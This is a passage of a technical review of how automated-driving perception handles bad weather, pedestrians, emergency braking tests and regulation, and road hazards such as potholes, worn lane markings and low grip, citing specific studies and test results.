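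In *RAF*, Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) used K-Radar, a collection of camera, lidar and radar recordings in seven types of weather, to test a detector that combines a camera with radar. The detector scored 66 out of 100 in fog but only 40 in normal weather. Fog cannot improve a camera's view, so the fog recordings must have been easier for some other reason, such as closer cars or emptier roads.

Other tests found that fog does reduce accuracy. DAWN is a collection of about 1,000 real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms, with no official split into training and test images. Taylor and colleagues set one threshold for the whole collection, aiming for a 20% miss rate, and the detector missed 25% in fog. Sakaridis and colleagues tested networks that label every pixel of an image instead of drawing boxes. They trained a separate network for each condition, and the score for people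 was lowest in fog, at 54%, against 67% at night, 71% in rain and 78% in snow. They attributed this to lost contrast combined with how few pixels a distant person covers. The fog result from Mahin and colleagues therefore shows that cars were easy to detect in one set of foggy images, and it would be unwise to base operating conditions on it.

### Where the errors come from

Detectors are trained on too few images of bad weather. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) notes that the driving dataset BDD100K has few foggy images, and Sakaridis and colleagues found only 23 among the 10,000 images with pixel-by-pixel labels. Night images are much more common, making up about 40% of BDD100K's detection images, but Mahin and colleagues deliberately excluded them.

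The pixel-labelling networks give the clearest evidence of how much more training data would help. One of them scored 25% on ACDC's night images after training on clear-weather images, and 59% after training on 400 night images from ACDC. In fog the score rose from 46% to 69%, in rain from 50% to 74%, and in snow from 42% to 71%. Some of this gain comes from training on images of Swiss roads taken with a GoPro, like those in the test, but the test images clearly contained much of the information that the network failed to use after clear-weather training. Night remained the hardest condition for every network that Sakaridis and colleagues trained on all four conditions, which suggests that training cannot recover some of the loss, because the light never reached the camera.

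Reduced contrast affects a network from its first layer, where filters respond to differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels. If fog leaves 17% of the difference between a pedestrian's coat and the wall behind it, those filters respond 17% as strongly. Later layers were trained on stronger responses, so they give the pedestrian a lower score. If the score falls below the threshold, the vehicle discards the detection.

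Small objects leave less margin for error. Suppose a pedestrian 40 m away is 26 pixels high and 10 wide in the image that reaches the network. If the detector places its box 3 pixels too far to the side, the overlap is 0.54 and the detection counts. At 4 pixels, the overlap falls to 0.43 and the detection is scored as both a miss and a false alarm. A blurred outline can easily shift a box by one pixel. The same 4-pixel error hardly matters for a car 60 pixels wide.

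Networks may also rely too much on texture. They learn whatever distinguishes the classes in their training images, which may be the weave of a coat instead of a person's outline. Mahin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Geirhos and others, which found that networks trained on everyday photographs favour texture over shape and that training them to use shape made them more robust. Rain streaks and night-time image noise destroy fine texture while a person's outline is still visible. Reliance on texture would therefore fit the results, but none of the five detectors was tested for it.

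### Training on artificial fog

More bad-weather images would help, but annotators needed 3.3 hours on average to label the pixels of one ACDC image. Developers can instead add fog by computer to clear images that already have labels. Clear2Fog, a program by Mohamed and Huang, estimates how far away the object shown in each pixel is and then applies Koschmieder's formula. It takes the brightness of the fog from the most distant part of the image, usually the sky, and adjusts it to the range found in real fog.

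Mohamed and Huang added artificial fog to 270,000 images from the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection from the robotaxi company. One version had a uniform visibility of 150 m, and another had five levels of visibility from 50 to 300 m. They trained detectors on each version and on the clear originals, then tested them on 1,140 photographs of real fog from the Seeing Through Fog collection. Training on artificial fog made the detector slightly worse in real fog. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.065 when trained on the clear images, 0.063 with uniform fog and 0.059 with mixed fog. These scores are not comparable with those of Mahin and colleagues, who used different data and classes.

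Real images did far more. A detector trained on about 800 of the real fog photographs scored 0.255 on photographs it had not seen, although these images had also taught it the new cameras and roads. Mohamed and Huang then tried both together, training first on artificial fog and afterwards on the real photographs. They varied the learning rate, which controls how far the network changes with each batch of images:

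| First training | Score at the usual learning rate | Score at ten times the rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (real fog only) | 0.255 | – |
| Clear2Fog, one density | 0.245 | 0.257 |
| Clear2Fog, mixed densities | 0.249 | 0.261 |
| Multifog KITTI | 0.236 | 0.267 |

Training on artificial fog made the detector less accurate at the usual learning rate. Mohamed and Huang suggest that the network retained what it had learned from the artificial images, and that the higher rate let it adapt to real fog. The largest gain, 0.012, came from Multifog KITTI, an older set of 7,481 artificially foggy images. Clear2Fog's best gain was 0.006, about as much as its scores varied between repeated runs at the usual rate. The comparison is also a little unfair, because the detector trained only on real fog appears to have used only the usual rate and might have improved at the higher one too.

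In a separate experiment, Mohamed and Huang remade Multifog KITTI with Clear2Fog's method of estimating distance. After training on real fog, the detector's score rose to 0.279, the best in the study, although repeated runs varied by 0.011. People judged Clear2Fog's images more realistic than the original Multifog KITTI's in 93% of 440 comparisons, so the images that look most realistic to people are evidently not always the best for training a detector.

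### Adapting the network or cleaning the image

Domain adaptation uses unlabelled bad-weather images, which are much cheaper than labelled ones. In a common version, the detector trains on labelled clear images and unlabelled foggy ones, while a second network learns to classify each image as clear or foggy from the detector's internal signals. The detector learns to make these signals indistinguishable between the two kinds of image, so that what it has learned about cars in clear air should also work in fog.

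Adaptation has worked well on artificial fog. Taylor and colleagues list a 2018 method that raised mAP50 from 0.19 to 0.28 on street scenes with computer-generated fog, and a 2023 method, DA-Detect, that raised it from 0.23 to 0.42. DA-Detect came close to the 0.46 reached by a detector trained with labels for the foggy scenes. But when Taylor and colleagues ran it on the real fog in DAWN, it scored 0.204, against 0.214 for what appears to be the unadapted detector. Sakaridis and colleagues found a similar problem in 2021 with networks that label each pixel of an image. Six of the eight adaptation methods they tested did worse on ACDC than no adaptation, and the best of the eight did worse than a network trained on 100 labelled ACDC images.

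Image restoration, such as dehazing, cleans the picture without changing the detector. Results on real images are no more encouraging than those in simulated fog. *Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison by Gupta and colleagues in which the restored images did not necessarily give the best detection. A restoration program usually learns to make pictures look clean, and may smooth away faint edges that the detector could have used.

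Training the restoration and the detector together seems to work better, so that the filters learn to help detection. According to Taylor and colleagues, a 2022 detector of this kind scored 0.37 on photographs of real haze, while the same detector trained on the same data without the filters scored 0.31. That gain of 0.06 is larger than any gain from Clear2Fog, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

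### Larger networks

A larger network is more accurate in both clear and bad conditions, but it loses a similar share of its accuracy when conditions worsen. In tests by Mahin and colleagues, YOLOv8m, a larger version of YOLOv8n, raised mAP50 from 0.60 to 0.67 in clear weather and from 0.26 to 0.32 at night. Averaged over the four bad conditions, YOLOv8n kept 73% of its clear-weather score and YOLOv8m kept 75%. Faster R-CNN kept 80%, so Mahin and colleagues rank it as the most robust. But a pedestrian's safety depends on the absolute score, not the share retained, and Faster R-CNN scored lower than YOLO11m in clear weather and still trailed it at night, with 0.28 against 0.32.

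DETR scored lowest in every condition, with 0.28 even in clear weather. All five detectors were trained at the same learning rate, which is ten times the one DETR's designers used, so its low scores may be weak evidence about transformers.

Most current detectors start from a network already trained on a large set of everyday photographs. Taylor and colleagues used one of these, YOLOv8x, the largest of its generation, and it missed 11% to 18% of objects even at the lowest threshold they tried. None of these studies tested the much larger vision models trained on hundreds of millions of images. Those models might perform better, since their training images presumably include plenty of rain and darkness, but they would also have to run many times a second on a car's computer.

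### Adding lidar and radar

Lidar and radar measure distance, so a detector that uses them can place a box in three dimensions. Park and colleagues took an existing detector that combines lidar with 4D radar and added a camera. These are its scores for saloon cars on K-Radar, where 100 is perfect and a box seen from above must overlap the true one by at least half:

| Weather | Lidar and radar | Lidar, radar and camera |
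|---|---|---|
| Normal | 76.8 | 82.0 |
| Overcast | 88.6 | 88.2 |
| Fog | 89.7 | 93.9 |
| Rain | 78.2 | 82.6 |
| Sleet | 59.3 | 63.0 |
| Light snow | 80.9 | 88.5 |
| Heavy snow | 53.8 | 60.4 |

In these tests, rain hardly affects accuracy, but sleet and heavy snow reduce it. In severe weather, both lidar and radar may receive only a few echoes from a car. Radar cannot simply replace the other sensors. A detector with only camera and radar scored 42 across all weather conditions, and adding lidar raised the score to 66.

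Adding the camera raised this detector's score over all weathers from 77.5 to 78.6 at best. The score reached 82.0 once Park and colleagues trained the network to recognise when to ignore the camera, and the table shows that version. They labelled the recordings by whether the camera's view was clear, partly blocked or completely blocked by snow, rain or fog. From these labels the network learned to estimate how reliable each part of the image was, by checking whether it agreed with the lidar and radar, and to give less weight to the unreliable parts. Without this step, a completely blocked camera lowered the score from 59 to 56 in one detector and from 39 to 25 in another. With it, both detectors did about as well as if they had no camera. When the network had to learn to estimate reliability without the labels, the overall score was lower than with no weighting.

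These detectors also had an advantage over those of Mahin and colleagues, because they were trained in the same types of weather in which they were tested. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) points out that many tests of lidar-radar detectors share this design. Even a detector trained in sleet scores only about 60 in it, and how well it would do in a type of weather absent from its training is largely unexplored. The scores do not cover pedestrians.

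### What public models say about commercial ones

The losses that Mahin and colleagues measured do not predict those of a commercial system, because no manufacturer would knowingly sell a detector trained without images of rain or darkness. Manufacturers also have far more data. Mohamed and Huang used only part of a public sample of Waymo's recordings, and that part contains more than 20 times as many images as the training set of Mahin and colleagues. When Mohamed and Huang increased their training set from 10% of those images to all of them, scores rose by 19% to 30%. Commercial vehicles also have several cameras, often with lidar and radar, and can combine successive images. They very probably miss fewer people than YOLO11m, but manufacturers rarely publish miss rates by weather, so outsiders cannot tell how many fewer.

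Some of these findings should still apply to commercial systems. Their cameras also receive too little light at night, and a distant pedestrian covers few pixels in any image. Every manufacturer's data will also lack some combination of weather, place and object, and for that combination its detector will be like one trained on clear days and used at night. NHTSA is investigating crashes in poor visibility involving Tesla's system, even though Tesla has one of the largest collections of driving video in the world.

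## How reliably systems detect pedestrians and predict their movement

Pedestrians are harder to detect than cars. A person is about half a metre wide from the front. A parked van can hide them completely, and an umbrella or a pram changes their outline. Pedestrians can also stop or turn within a single step, which no car can do. To avoid hitting a pedestrian, a vehicle has to detect them, estimate their position and speed, and predict whether they will cross. It can succeed at one of these tasks and still fail at the next.

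### Detecting the person

Researchers often compare pedestrian detectors on CityPersons, a set of street images from Germany and neighbouring countries. The usual score is the share of pedestrians missed, or miss rate, averaged over confidence thresholds that produce between one false alarm per 100 images and one per image. CSP, a detector by Liu, Liao and colleagues (2019), had miss rates of 7% for people in almost full view and 49% for people who were largely hidden. Later detectors have lowered both rates, but they still miss largely hidden people more often.

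In the more recent tests by Mahin and colleagues, YOLO11m missed 45% of people even in clear weather. Much of the difference between this and the 7% on CityPersons probably comes from which people were counted. CityPersons scores usually leave out anyone less than 50 pixels tall, and the 7% also leaves out people behind cars or other pedestrians. In both cases the training and test images came from the same collection, which usually improves a detector's results. *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2021) found that specialised pedestrian detectors did well on the collection they were trained on but poorly on others, where general object detectors did better.

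### Which pedestrians detectors miss most

Detectors miss children more often than adults. In *Age and Gender Bias in Pedestrian Detection Algorithms* (2019), Brandão labelled people in an older set of photographs by age and sex, then used the photographs to test the 24 best detectors from another benchmark, Caltech Pedestrian. All 24 had a higher miss rate for children, while the differences between men and women were not statistically significant. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023, later revised), Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight newer detectors on 8,311 street images. The miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults.

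Children's smaller size probably explains part of this gap. A 1.1 m child 26 m away looks as tall in the image as a 1.7 m adult 40 m away. A detector that needs a person to be at least that tall in the image will therefore detect the child later, when the car has 14 m less in which to stop.

The evidence on skin tone is less settled. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) sorted pedestrians in BDD100K into lighter-skinned and darker-skinned groups. Detectors such as Faster R-CNN scored about 5 percentage points lower for the darker-skinned group, and neither the time of day nor how much of each person was hidden explained the difference. The first version of *Bias Behind the Wheel* reported a gap of 7.5 points, but the summary of the revised version emphasises age and no longer gives a figure for skin tone. The paper also had only 3,513 labels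 for skin tone, compared with 20,115 for age. All these tests used public detectors, so they don't measure the gaps in cars on sale.

Much less is known about how reliably systems detect people who use wheelchairs or walking aids, because few of them appear in the usual image collections. In *X-World*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2021) found no large standard benchmark that included them, and built a simulator to produce images of pedestrians with wheelchairs and canes. A wheelchair hides part of the body, and its user is shorter than a standing adult and moves without a stride. People crouching or lying on the road pose a similar problem, since their outlines match few training examples. Unusual outlines can also lead systems to misclassify people. Before an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, its software repeatedly changed its classification of her as she pushed a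 bicycle across the road.

### Estimating position and speed

A camera measures direction well but distance badly. Suppose the camera is 1.4 m above the road and a pedestrian 40 m away is 26 pixels tall in the image. Her feet are then about 21 pixels below the horizon. If the detector places the bottom of her bounding box one pixel too high, the software calculates a distance of 42 m instead of 40 m. A one-pixel error to the side shifts her calculated position by less than 7 cm. Lidar avoids most of the distance error because it measures distance directly.

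Results on nuScenes, a public collection of recordings from Boston and Singapore, show the same difference between sensors. CenterPoint, a lidar-based detector by Yin, Zhou and Krähenbühl (2021), had average errors of 0.26 m in position and 0.29 m/s in speed. BEVFormer, a camera-only detector by Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), had average errors of 0.58 m and 0.38 m/s. These figures combine pedestrians with other kinds of object and cover only detections within 2 m of a real object, so they leave out the misses and the worst errors.

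Small errors in a pedestrian's measured position can produce large errors in estimated speed. If each position is typically off by 0.3 m and the tracker compares two positions half a second apart, the speed is typically off by about 0.85 m/s, more than half of walking pace. Comparing positions two seconds apart cuts the error to about 0.2 m/s, but the tracker then takes longer to detect that the pedestrian has stopped or started to run.

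### Predicting whether she will cross

The simplest way to predict a pedestrian's path is to assume she will keep walking in a straight line at her present speed. This works well for somebody already halfway across but badly at the kerb, where some people stop and others carry on without slowing down. Neural networks therefore also use her posture, whether she has looked towards the car, her distance from the kerb, the traffic lights and crossing markings, and the car's speed, since people are more willing to step out in front of a slow car.

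Many published predictors learn from JAAD (2017) and PIE (2019), two collections of dashboard video labelled with what each pedestrian does and where they look. In *Benchmark for Evaluating Pedestrian Action Prediction*, Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos (2021) gave predictors about half a second of video and asked them to predict whether the person would start to cross one to two seconds later. Their own network, PCPA, was right for 87% of pedestrians in PIE and 85% in JAAD. When they counted only the JAAD pedestrians who were crossing or about to cross, its accuracy fell to 58%, and it did no better than chance at ranking people by how likely they were to cross. The score on the full JAAD collection is higher because many of the people in it are walking along the pavement with no reason to cross, which makes them easy to classify.

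A predictor that is 87% accurate can still raise many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100 people near the kerb are about to cross, and the predictor is right for 87% of those who cross and 87% of those who don't. It will miss one or two of the 10 and wrongly predict that about 12 of the other 90 will cross. A car that braked for every predicted crossing would brake more often for people who weren't going to cross than for people who were.

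Scores also fall when the test uses a different dataset. *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors* (Gesnouin et al., 2022) found that leading predictors transferred poorly, however well they had done on the dataset they were trained on. PIE contains only about 1,800 pedestrians, all in Toronto, so a network can easily learn local habits, such as where people wait at a particular type of junction. The datasets also differ in camera angle, the share of people who cross and how annotators defined the start of a crossing. Robotaxi companies have far more video, and their fleets' pedestrian injury rates are better evidence of how well their systems perform than these benchmarks.

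A wrong prediction can cause a collision even when detection is perfect. Suppose the car on the wet evening is travelling at 50 km/h and brakes at 6 m/s². It first detects the pedestrian 30 m ahead, when she is 1.5 m from the kerb, and detects her in every image after that. If the system predicts that she will cross and applies the brakes within half a second, the car stops about 7 m short of her. If it predicts that she will wait, the car keeps its speed until she steps into the road about a second later, and the system needs another half-second to react. By then the car is 8 m away, and it hits her at about 35 km/h.

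### Emergency braking by day and at night

Automatic emergency braking avoids much of the prediction problem by waiting until a collision is close. This leaves it very little time to brake, so late detection is a serious problem. It is also one of the few perception systems that outsiders can test in cars on sale, by driving the cars at a dummy on a track.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by car insurers, has run thousands of these tests. In *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin*, Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues (2024) analysed 5,894 runs with 212 vehicles from model years 2018 to 2023. They compared the braking each car needed with what was physically possible. On average, the cars could still avoid the dummy at up to 67 km/h in daylight or at night with high beams, but only up to 49 km/h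 at night with low beams. Stopping from 67 km/h takes almost twice the distance needed from 49 km/h.

These limits are probably too favourable. Kidd and colleagues started with 6,919 runs and removed those in which the car did not brake automatically, along with invalid runs and outliers. The limits therefore describe only how well a car does once its system has responded to the dummy.

In night-time tests by AAA, the American motoring association, cars avoided none of the collisions with a pedestrian dummy in 2019 and 60% in 2025, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Pedestrian safety tech improving, but still inconsistent at night, AAA finds*. Carscoops reports that one of the four vehicles tested, a 2025 Toyota Camry, avoided every collision at night. If all four made the same number of runs, the other three avoided fewer than half between them. The remaining 40% may include cases where the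 car detected the dummy too late, although Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025) describes them as failures to detect it.

In AAA's 2019 daylight tests at 32 km/h, cars hit an adult dummy crossing in the open in 60% of runs and a child dummy running out from between parked cars in 89%. The child dummy was smaller, faster and hidden at first, so we can't tell from the test how much its size mattered. Being hidden would have been enough to make the test hard. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van at 2 m/s and comes into view 1.5 m from the car's path. The car has 0.75 seconds before the child is in its path. At 30 km/h, braking hard on a dry road (8 m/s²), it can stop in time if the brakes take hold within 0.23 seconds of the child appearing. At 40 km/h they must take hold within 0.06 seconds, which is less than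 the 0.1 seconds between images at ten images a second. So a car passing parked vans can protect a child only if it is already driving slowly.

Crashes on public roads followed a similar pattern. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) found that vehicles with pedestrian emergency braking hit pedestrians 27% less often than vehicles without it, but no less often on unlit roads at night. Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2022) gives the reductions as 32% in daylight and 33% on lit roads after dark, with none on roads with speed limits above 50 mph (80 km/h). It also cites NHTSA figures that 34% of US pedestrian deaths from 2015 to 2019 happened on unlit roads at night. The systems in the IIHS study were older than the ones AAA tested in 2025, and newer cars may do better.

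### Why reflective clothing can make things worse

Reflective clothing helps human drivers see people at night, particularly when strips on the wrists, ankles and other joints show the movement of a walking body. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested for IIHS whether it also helps automatic braking. They drove three 2023 small SUVs (a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester) at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy on a crossing. The dummy crossed from either side of the road and wore black, white, black with a reflective running jacket, or black with reflective strips at the joints. Lighting at the crossing was 0, 10 or 20 lux; the US Federal Highway Administration recommends 20. They ran each combination up to three times, usually with low beams.

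The cars hit the dummy in 59% of 167 runs, but the average says little about any of them. The Subaru hit it in 2% of its runs, the Honda in 84% and the Mazda in 88%. For the Mazda, the average reduction in speed before impact was:

| Dummy's clothing | No street lighting | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| White | about 34% | about 34% | about 34% |
| Black with reflective jacket | 53% | 58% | 62% |
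| Black with reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The jacket helped the Mazda on dark roads, but the car did not brake at all for the strips. The Honda did not brake for either the jacket or the strips under any lighting. It braked for plain black and plain white clothing when the crossing had street lighting. On an unlit road, using low beams, it did not brake for black clothing, but with high beams it cut its speed by 40%. The Subaru stopped in time in every run except one, in which the dummy wore the strips at 10 lux.

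Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may detect the strips as separate pieces instead of as a person. This would be a domain shift caused by clothing, since bright bars on an otherwise invisible body look unlike the people in the ordinary street photographs used to train detectors. The result is worrying for road workers and emergency crews, who wear similar strips. However, their strips are usually on brightly coloured fabric, which the study did not test and which may preserve the outline. The exact percentages are uncertain because each combination had so few runs, but the Honda and the Mazda failed consistently with the strips. AAA's 2025 tests support the general finding. ConsumerAffairs reports that high-visibility clothing helped in some cases, but in others the systems stopped detecting the dummy altogether.

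The Subaru's success is also relevant to the debate over cameras and radar. It uses two forward-facing cameras, while the Honda and the Mazda combine a camera with radar. A system with two cameras can measure distance by comparing their images, which may help it separate a person from the background regardless of clothing. Radar evidently wasn't enough to prevent the failures of the Honda and the Mazda, but three cars are too few to show which sensors are best.

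Kidd and Spivey also criticise the tests for using standard dummies, which may encourage manufacturers to tune their software to the dummy and neglect the variety of real pedestrians. They recommend varying the dummies' clothing. The same argument applies to wheelchairs and unusual postures, because a good result with a walking dummy is no evidence that a car will brake for someone in a wheelchair.

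### The US standard, FMVSS 127

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127 will require automatic emergency braking for vehicles and pedestrians on new cars and light trucks in the United States. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires systems to warn the driver and brake for pedestrians at speeds between 10 and 73 km/h. Systems must detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness, and the car must not touch the dummy in track tests. Two further tests check that the car does not brake without cause. The standard also requires a form of degradation detection, in which the system warns the driver when a fault or a blocked sensor leaves it unable to meet the standard.

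Carmakers objected most strongly to the no-contact rule. They asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h and to let a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five of seven runs. NHTSA refused both requests. The carmakers had some reason to ask for repeated runs, because a car that avoids the dummy 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of getting through 20 separate runs without hitting it. But five out of seven is a lenient test, because a car that hits the dummy in three runs out of ten would still pass about 65% of the time.

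The two sides also disagreed about whether the standard was achievable. NHTSA pointed to a car that cost less than average and had met the requirements without being designed for them. It also cited IIHS tests at 70 km/h, in which the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary car in every run rose from 10% for 2023 models to 56% for 2024 models. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, replied that NHTSA's successful car had made contact in at least one run of the hardest test. The Alliance sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the following month, according to The National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

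A system that brakes on weaker evidence will hit fewer pedestrians but will also brake more often when nothing is in the way, and these false alarms are a large part of the dispute. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* reports that the trade group's head, John Bozzella, argues the standard would make cars brake unpredictably. Land Line's *NHTSA* gives an example from heavy lorries, which FMVSS 127 does not cover. NHTSA has been investigating certain Freightliner lorries since 2023, after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle, some of which ended with the lorry stopped in its lane.

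On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers to meet its automatic emergency braking standard from September 2029 to September 2031. The proposal is open for public comment for 60 days, and the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA issues a final rule, although the headline of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests the change is already final. The agency says the technology has progressed less than it expected. In 2024, it had expected many vehicles to meet the standard early, but in its preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light.

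Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. In a statement quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), the group finds the delay hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed up deployment of automated vehicles, which also depend on automatic braking. NHTSA has estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year, so if manufacturers could have met the earlier date, the delay would allow deaths and injuries that the standard could have prevented.

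Nearly all new US vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) have some form of emergency braking, because 20 manufacturers promised in 2016 to fit it. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have kept that promise for the heaviest vehicles it covered. But vehicles with emergency braking can still brake badly for pedestrians. When IIHS (2026) first tested cargo vans and heavy pickups, marginal and poor ratings were common, although two electric vans, the Chevrolet BrightDrop 400 and the Rivian RCV-Delivery 500, earned good ratings for avoiding pedestrians.

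## How well systems judge potholes, standing water, ice and grip

A car that detects a pedestrian in good time can still hit her if the road is more slippery than its software assumes. The software has to detect damage and objects in the way, such as a pothole or a fallen ladder. It also has to estimate the friction coefficient, μ, which is the greatest grip force between tyre and road divided by the load on the tyre. A system can do either task well and the other badly, because ice can be smooth and a road full of potholes can have excellent grip.

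### Finding potholes and cracks

The most common method, as with pedestrians, is to use a neural network that draws labelled boxes on camera images. Many researchers train and test these networks on RDD2022, a collection of 47,420 road images from India, Japan, the Czech Republic, Norway, the United States and China. *AI and Remote Sensing for Resilient and Sustainable Built Environments* (2025) reports that the images contain more than 55,000 damaged spots. The four main classes of damage are cracks along the road, cracks across it, "alligator" cracks that look like reptile skin, and potholes.

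Researchers usually score road-damage detectors by F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R). *Crowdsensing-based Road Damage Detection Challenge* (Arya et al., 2022) reports that the winner of an international contest scored 0.76 on images from all six countries. *StripRFNet* (2025), a network designed for long, thin cracks, reached about 0.80. A detector with that score can miss about one damaged spot in five. A road authority can tolerate this because it can survey the road again, but a car gets only one pass, so it needs a detector that rarely misses deep potholes. An F1 score averaged over all types of damage doesn't show how often a detector misses them.

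These scores also come from test images taken in the same countries as the training images. In a new country, the asphalt and the way road crews patch it are different, and usually the camera is too. In RDD2022, the American images come from Google Street View and some of the Chinese ones from a drone. *Self-Supervised Visual Prompting for Cross-Domain Road Damage Detection* (2025) describes poor transfer to new settings as an obstacle to using such detectors, since engineers would have to label new images for each place. It tries to adapt a network with unlabelled images instead. Even a test within one country can be too easy. *StripRFNet* divided its Chinese images at random into training, validation and test sets, so one photograph of a stretch of road could be in the training set and another in the test set.

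Camera systems can mistake oil stains, fresh repairs and the shadows of branches for potholes, because a dry pothole appears mainly as a dark patch. Rain makes potholes harder to recognise by filling them with water that lies level with the road and reflects the sky. In the image, a filled pothole looks like a puddle, and a puddle 1 cm deep looks the same as one 15 cm deep.

Distance is also a problem, because a car's camera views the road at a shallow angle. To the camera in the pedestrian example, mounted 1.4 m above the ground, a pothole half a metre long and 5 cm deep is about 15 pixels wide but only one pixel high at 20 m. At 10 m it is four pixels high, but a car at 50 km/h will reach it in 0.7 seconds.

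### Measuring the shape of the surface

A system can avoid some of these problems by measuring the shape of the road. Software uses distances from a stereo camera (two cameras side by side) to fit a smooth surface to the road, then looks for points below it. A shadow has no depth, so it should no longer cause a false alarm. *Road Environment Perception for Safe and Comfortable Driving* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) cites a set of potholes reconstructed from stereo images to within 2.23 mm.

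That accuracy does not carry over to a pothole far ahead, because a stereo camera's distance error grows with the square of the distance. An error of 2 mm at 1 m would become 80 cm at 20 m. The pothole's near edge also hides the bottom, because the line of sight from a height of 1.4 m drops only 3.5 cm over the length of the half-metre pothole 20 m away. Lidar also records few points in a distant pothole. If a lidar 2 m above the ground fires its rays 0.1 degrees apart, neighbouring rays hit the road about 35 cm apart at 20 m, and only one or two rows of points fall inside the hole. Guo and colleagues describe laser scanners that measure roads precisely, but these sit on dedicated survey vehicles and are expensive to buy and maintain.

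Vibration sensors are cheap and barely affected by light or weather. In 2008, a group at MIT put accelerometers and GPS receivers in seven Boston taxis and used the jolts to map potholes. The method detects a pothole only after a wheel has hit it, so it protects only the cars that come later.

Objects on the road are easier to measure than holes because they stick up into the line of sight. In *Lost and Found*, Pinggera and colleagues (2016) used stereo cameras to detect obstacles only 5 cm high at 20 m with few false alarms. Shape-based methods like this don't need to recognise the object, which is an advantage over detectors with a fixed list of classes that may not include mattresses or ladders. Even so, Waymo recalled more than 1,200 of its driverless cars in 2025 after minor crashes involving obstacles in the road, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless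 cars* (2026).

On 21 November 2026, Tesla began releasing version 15 of Full Self-Driving (Supervised) to a group of early testers. Tesla's release notes list better detection of potholes and better avoidance of deep standing water. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), which reproduces the notes, adds that the system had not recognised potholes or large bumps before. No published test supports Tesla's claims. The notes give no miss rate for either hazard, and their one large figure, a 25-fold improvement, refers to critical interventions in general.

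### Faded lane markings

A car can also lose its place on the road when lane markings wear away. A camera finds a line by the difference in brightness between paint and asphalt, and worn paint reduces that difference much as fog does. Wet markings are hardest to detect at night. Glass beads in the paint normally send headlight beams back towards the car, but a film of water over them reflects most of the light forwards. A seam of tar can also shine in low sun and look like a line.

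An undetected lane line is not immediately dangerous. At 50 km/h, a car 1.9 m wide that starts in the middle of a 3.5 m lane and points one degree off course drifts about 24 cm a second and crosses the edge of the lane after just over three seconds. That leaves time to switch to another guide, such as the line on the other side. Following the wrong line is more dangerous, because nothing then triggers a request for the driver to take over. In 2018 a Tesla using Autopilot, an earlier driver-assistance system, steered into the area between a motorway and an exit lane in Mountain View, California, where the markings were worn, and hit a concrete barrier, killing the driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2020 that the limits of the car's vision software had caused it to leave its lane.

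### How grip determines stopping distance

The distance d that a car needs to stop is the distance it covers before the brakes take hold plus the distance it covers while braking:

d = v·t + v²/(2μg)

Here v is the speed in metres per second, t the delay in seconds and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and with a delay of half a second, the first part is always 7 m. The second depends on μ. The surfaces in this table are typical examples, and the last column turns the formula round to find the highest speed from which the car can stop within 30 m:

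| Surface | μ | Stopping distance from 50 km/h | Highest speed for stopping in 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.8 | 19 m | 65 km/h |
| Wet asphalt | 0.5 | 27 m | 54 km/h |
| Packed snow | 0.3 | 40 m | 43 km/h |
| Ice | 0.1 | 105 m | 26 km/h |

Suppose the software uses a friction coefficient μ of 0.5 when the true value is 0.3, and an obstacle appears 30 m ahead. The software calculates that the car can stop with 3 m to spare, but the car brakes at only 2.9 m/s² over the last 23 m and hits the obstacle at about 27 km/h. It would have stopped in time from 43 km/h, but to choose that speed the software needed the correct μ before the obstacle appeared, not once the tyres started to slide.

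Errors in estimating grip matter most on slippery roads, because braking distance is inversely proportional to the friction coefficient, μ. At 50 km/h, a car that estimates μ at 0.8 when it is actually 0.7 needs about 2 m more to stop than it predicted. If it estimates 0.2 and the actual value is 0.1, it needs 49 m more.

### Judging grip from a camera image

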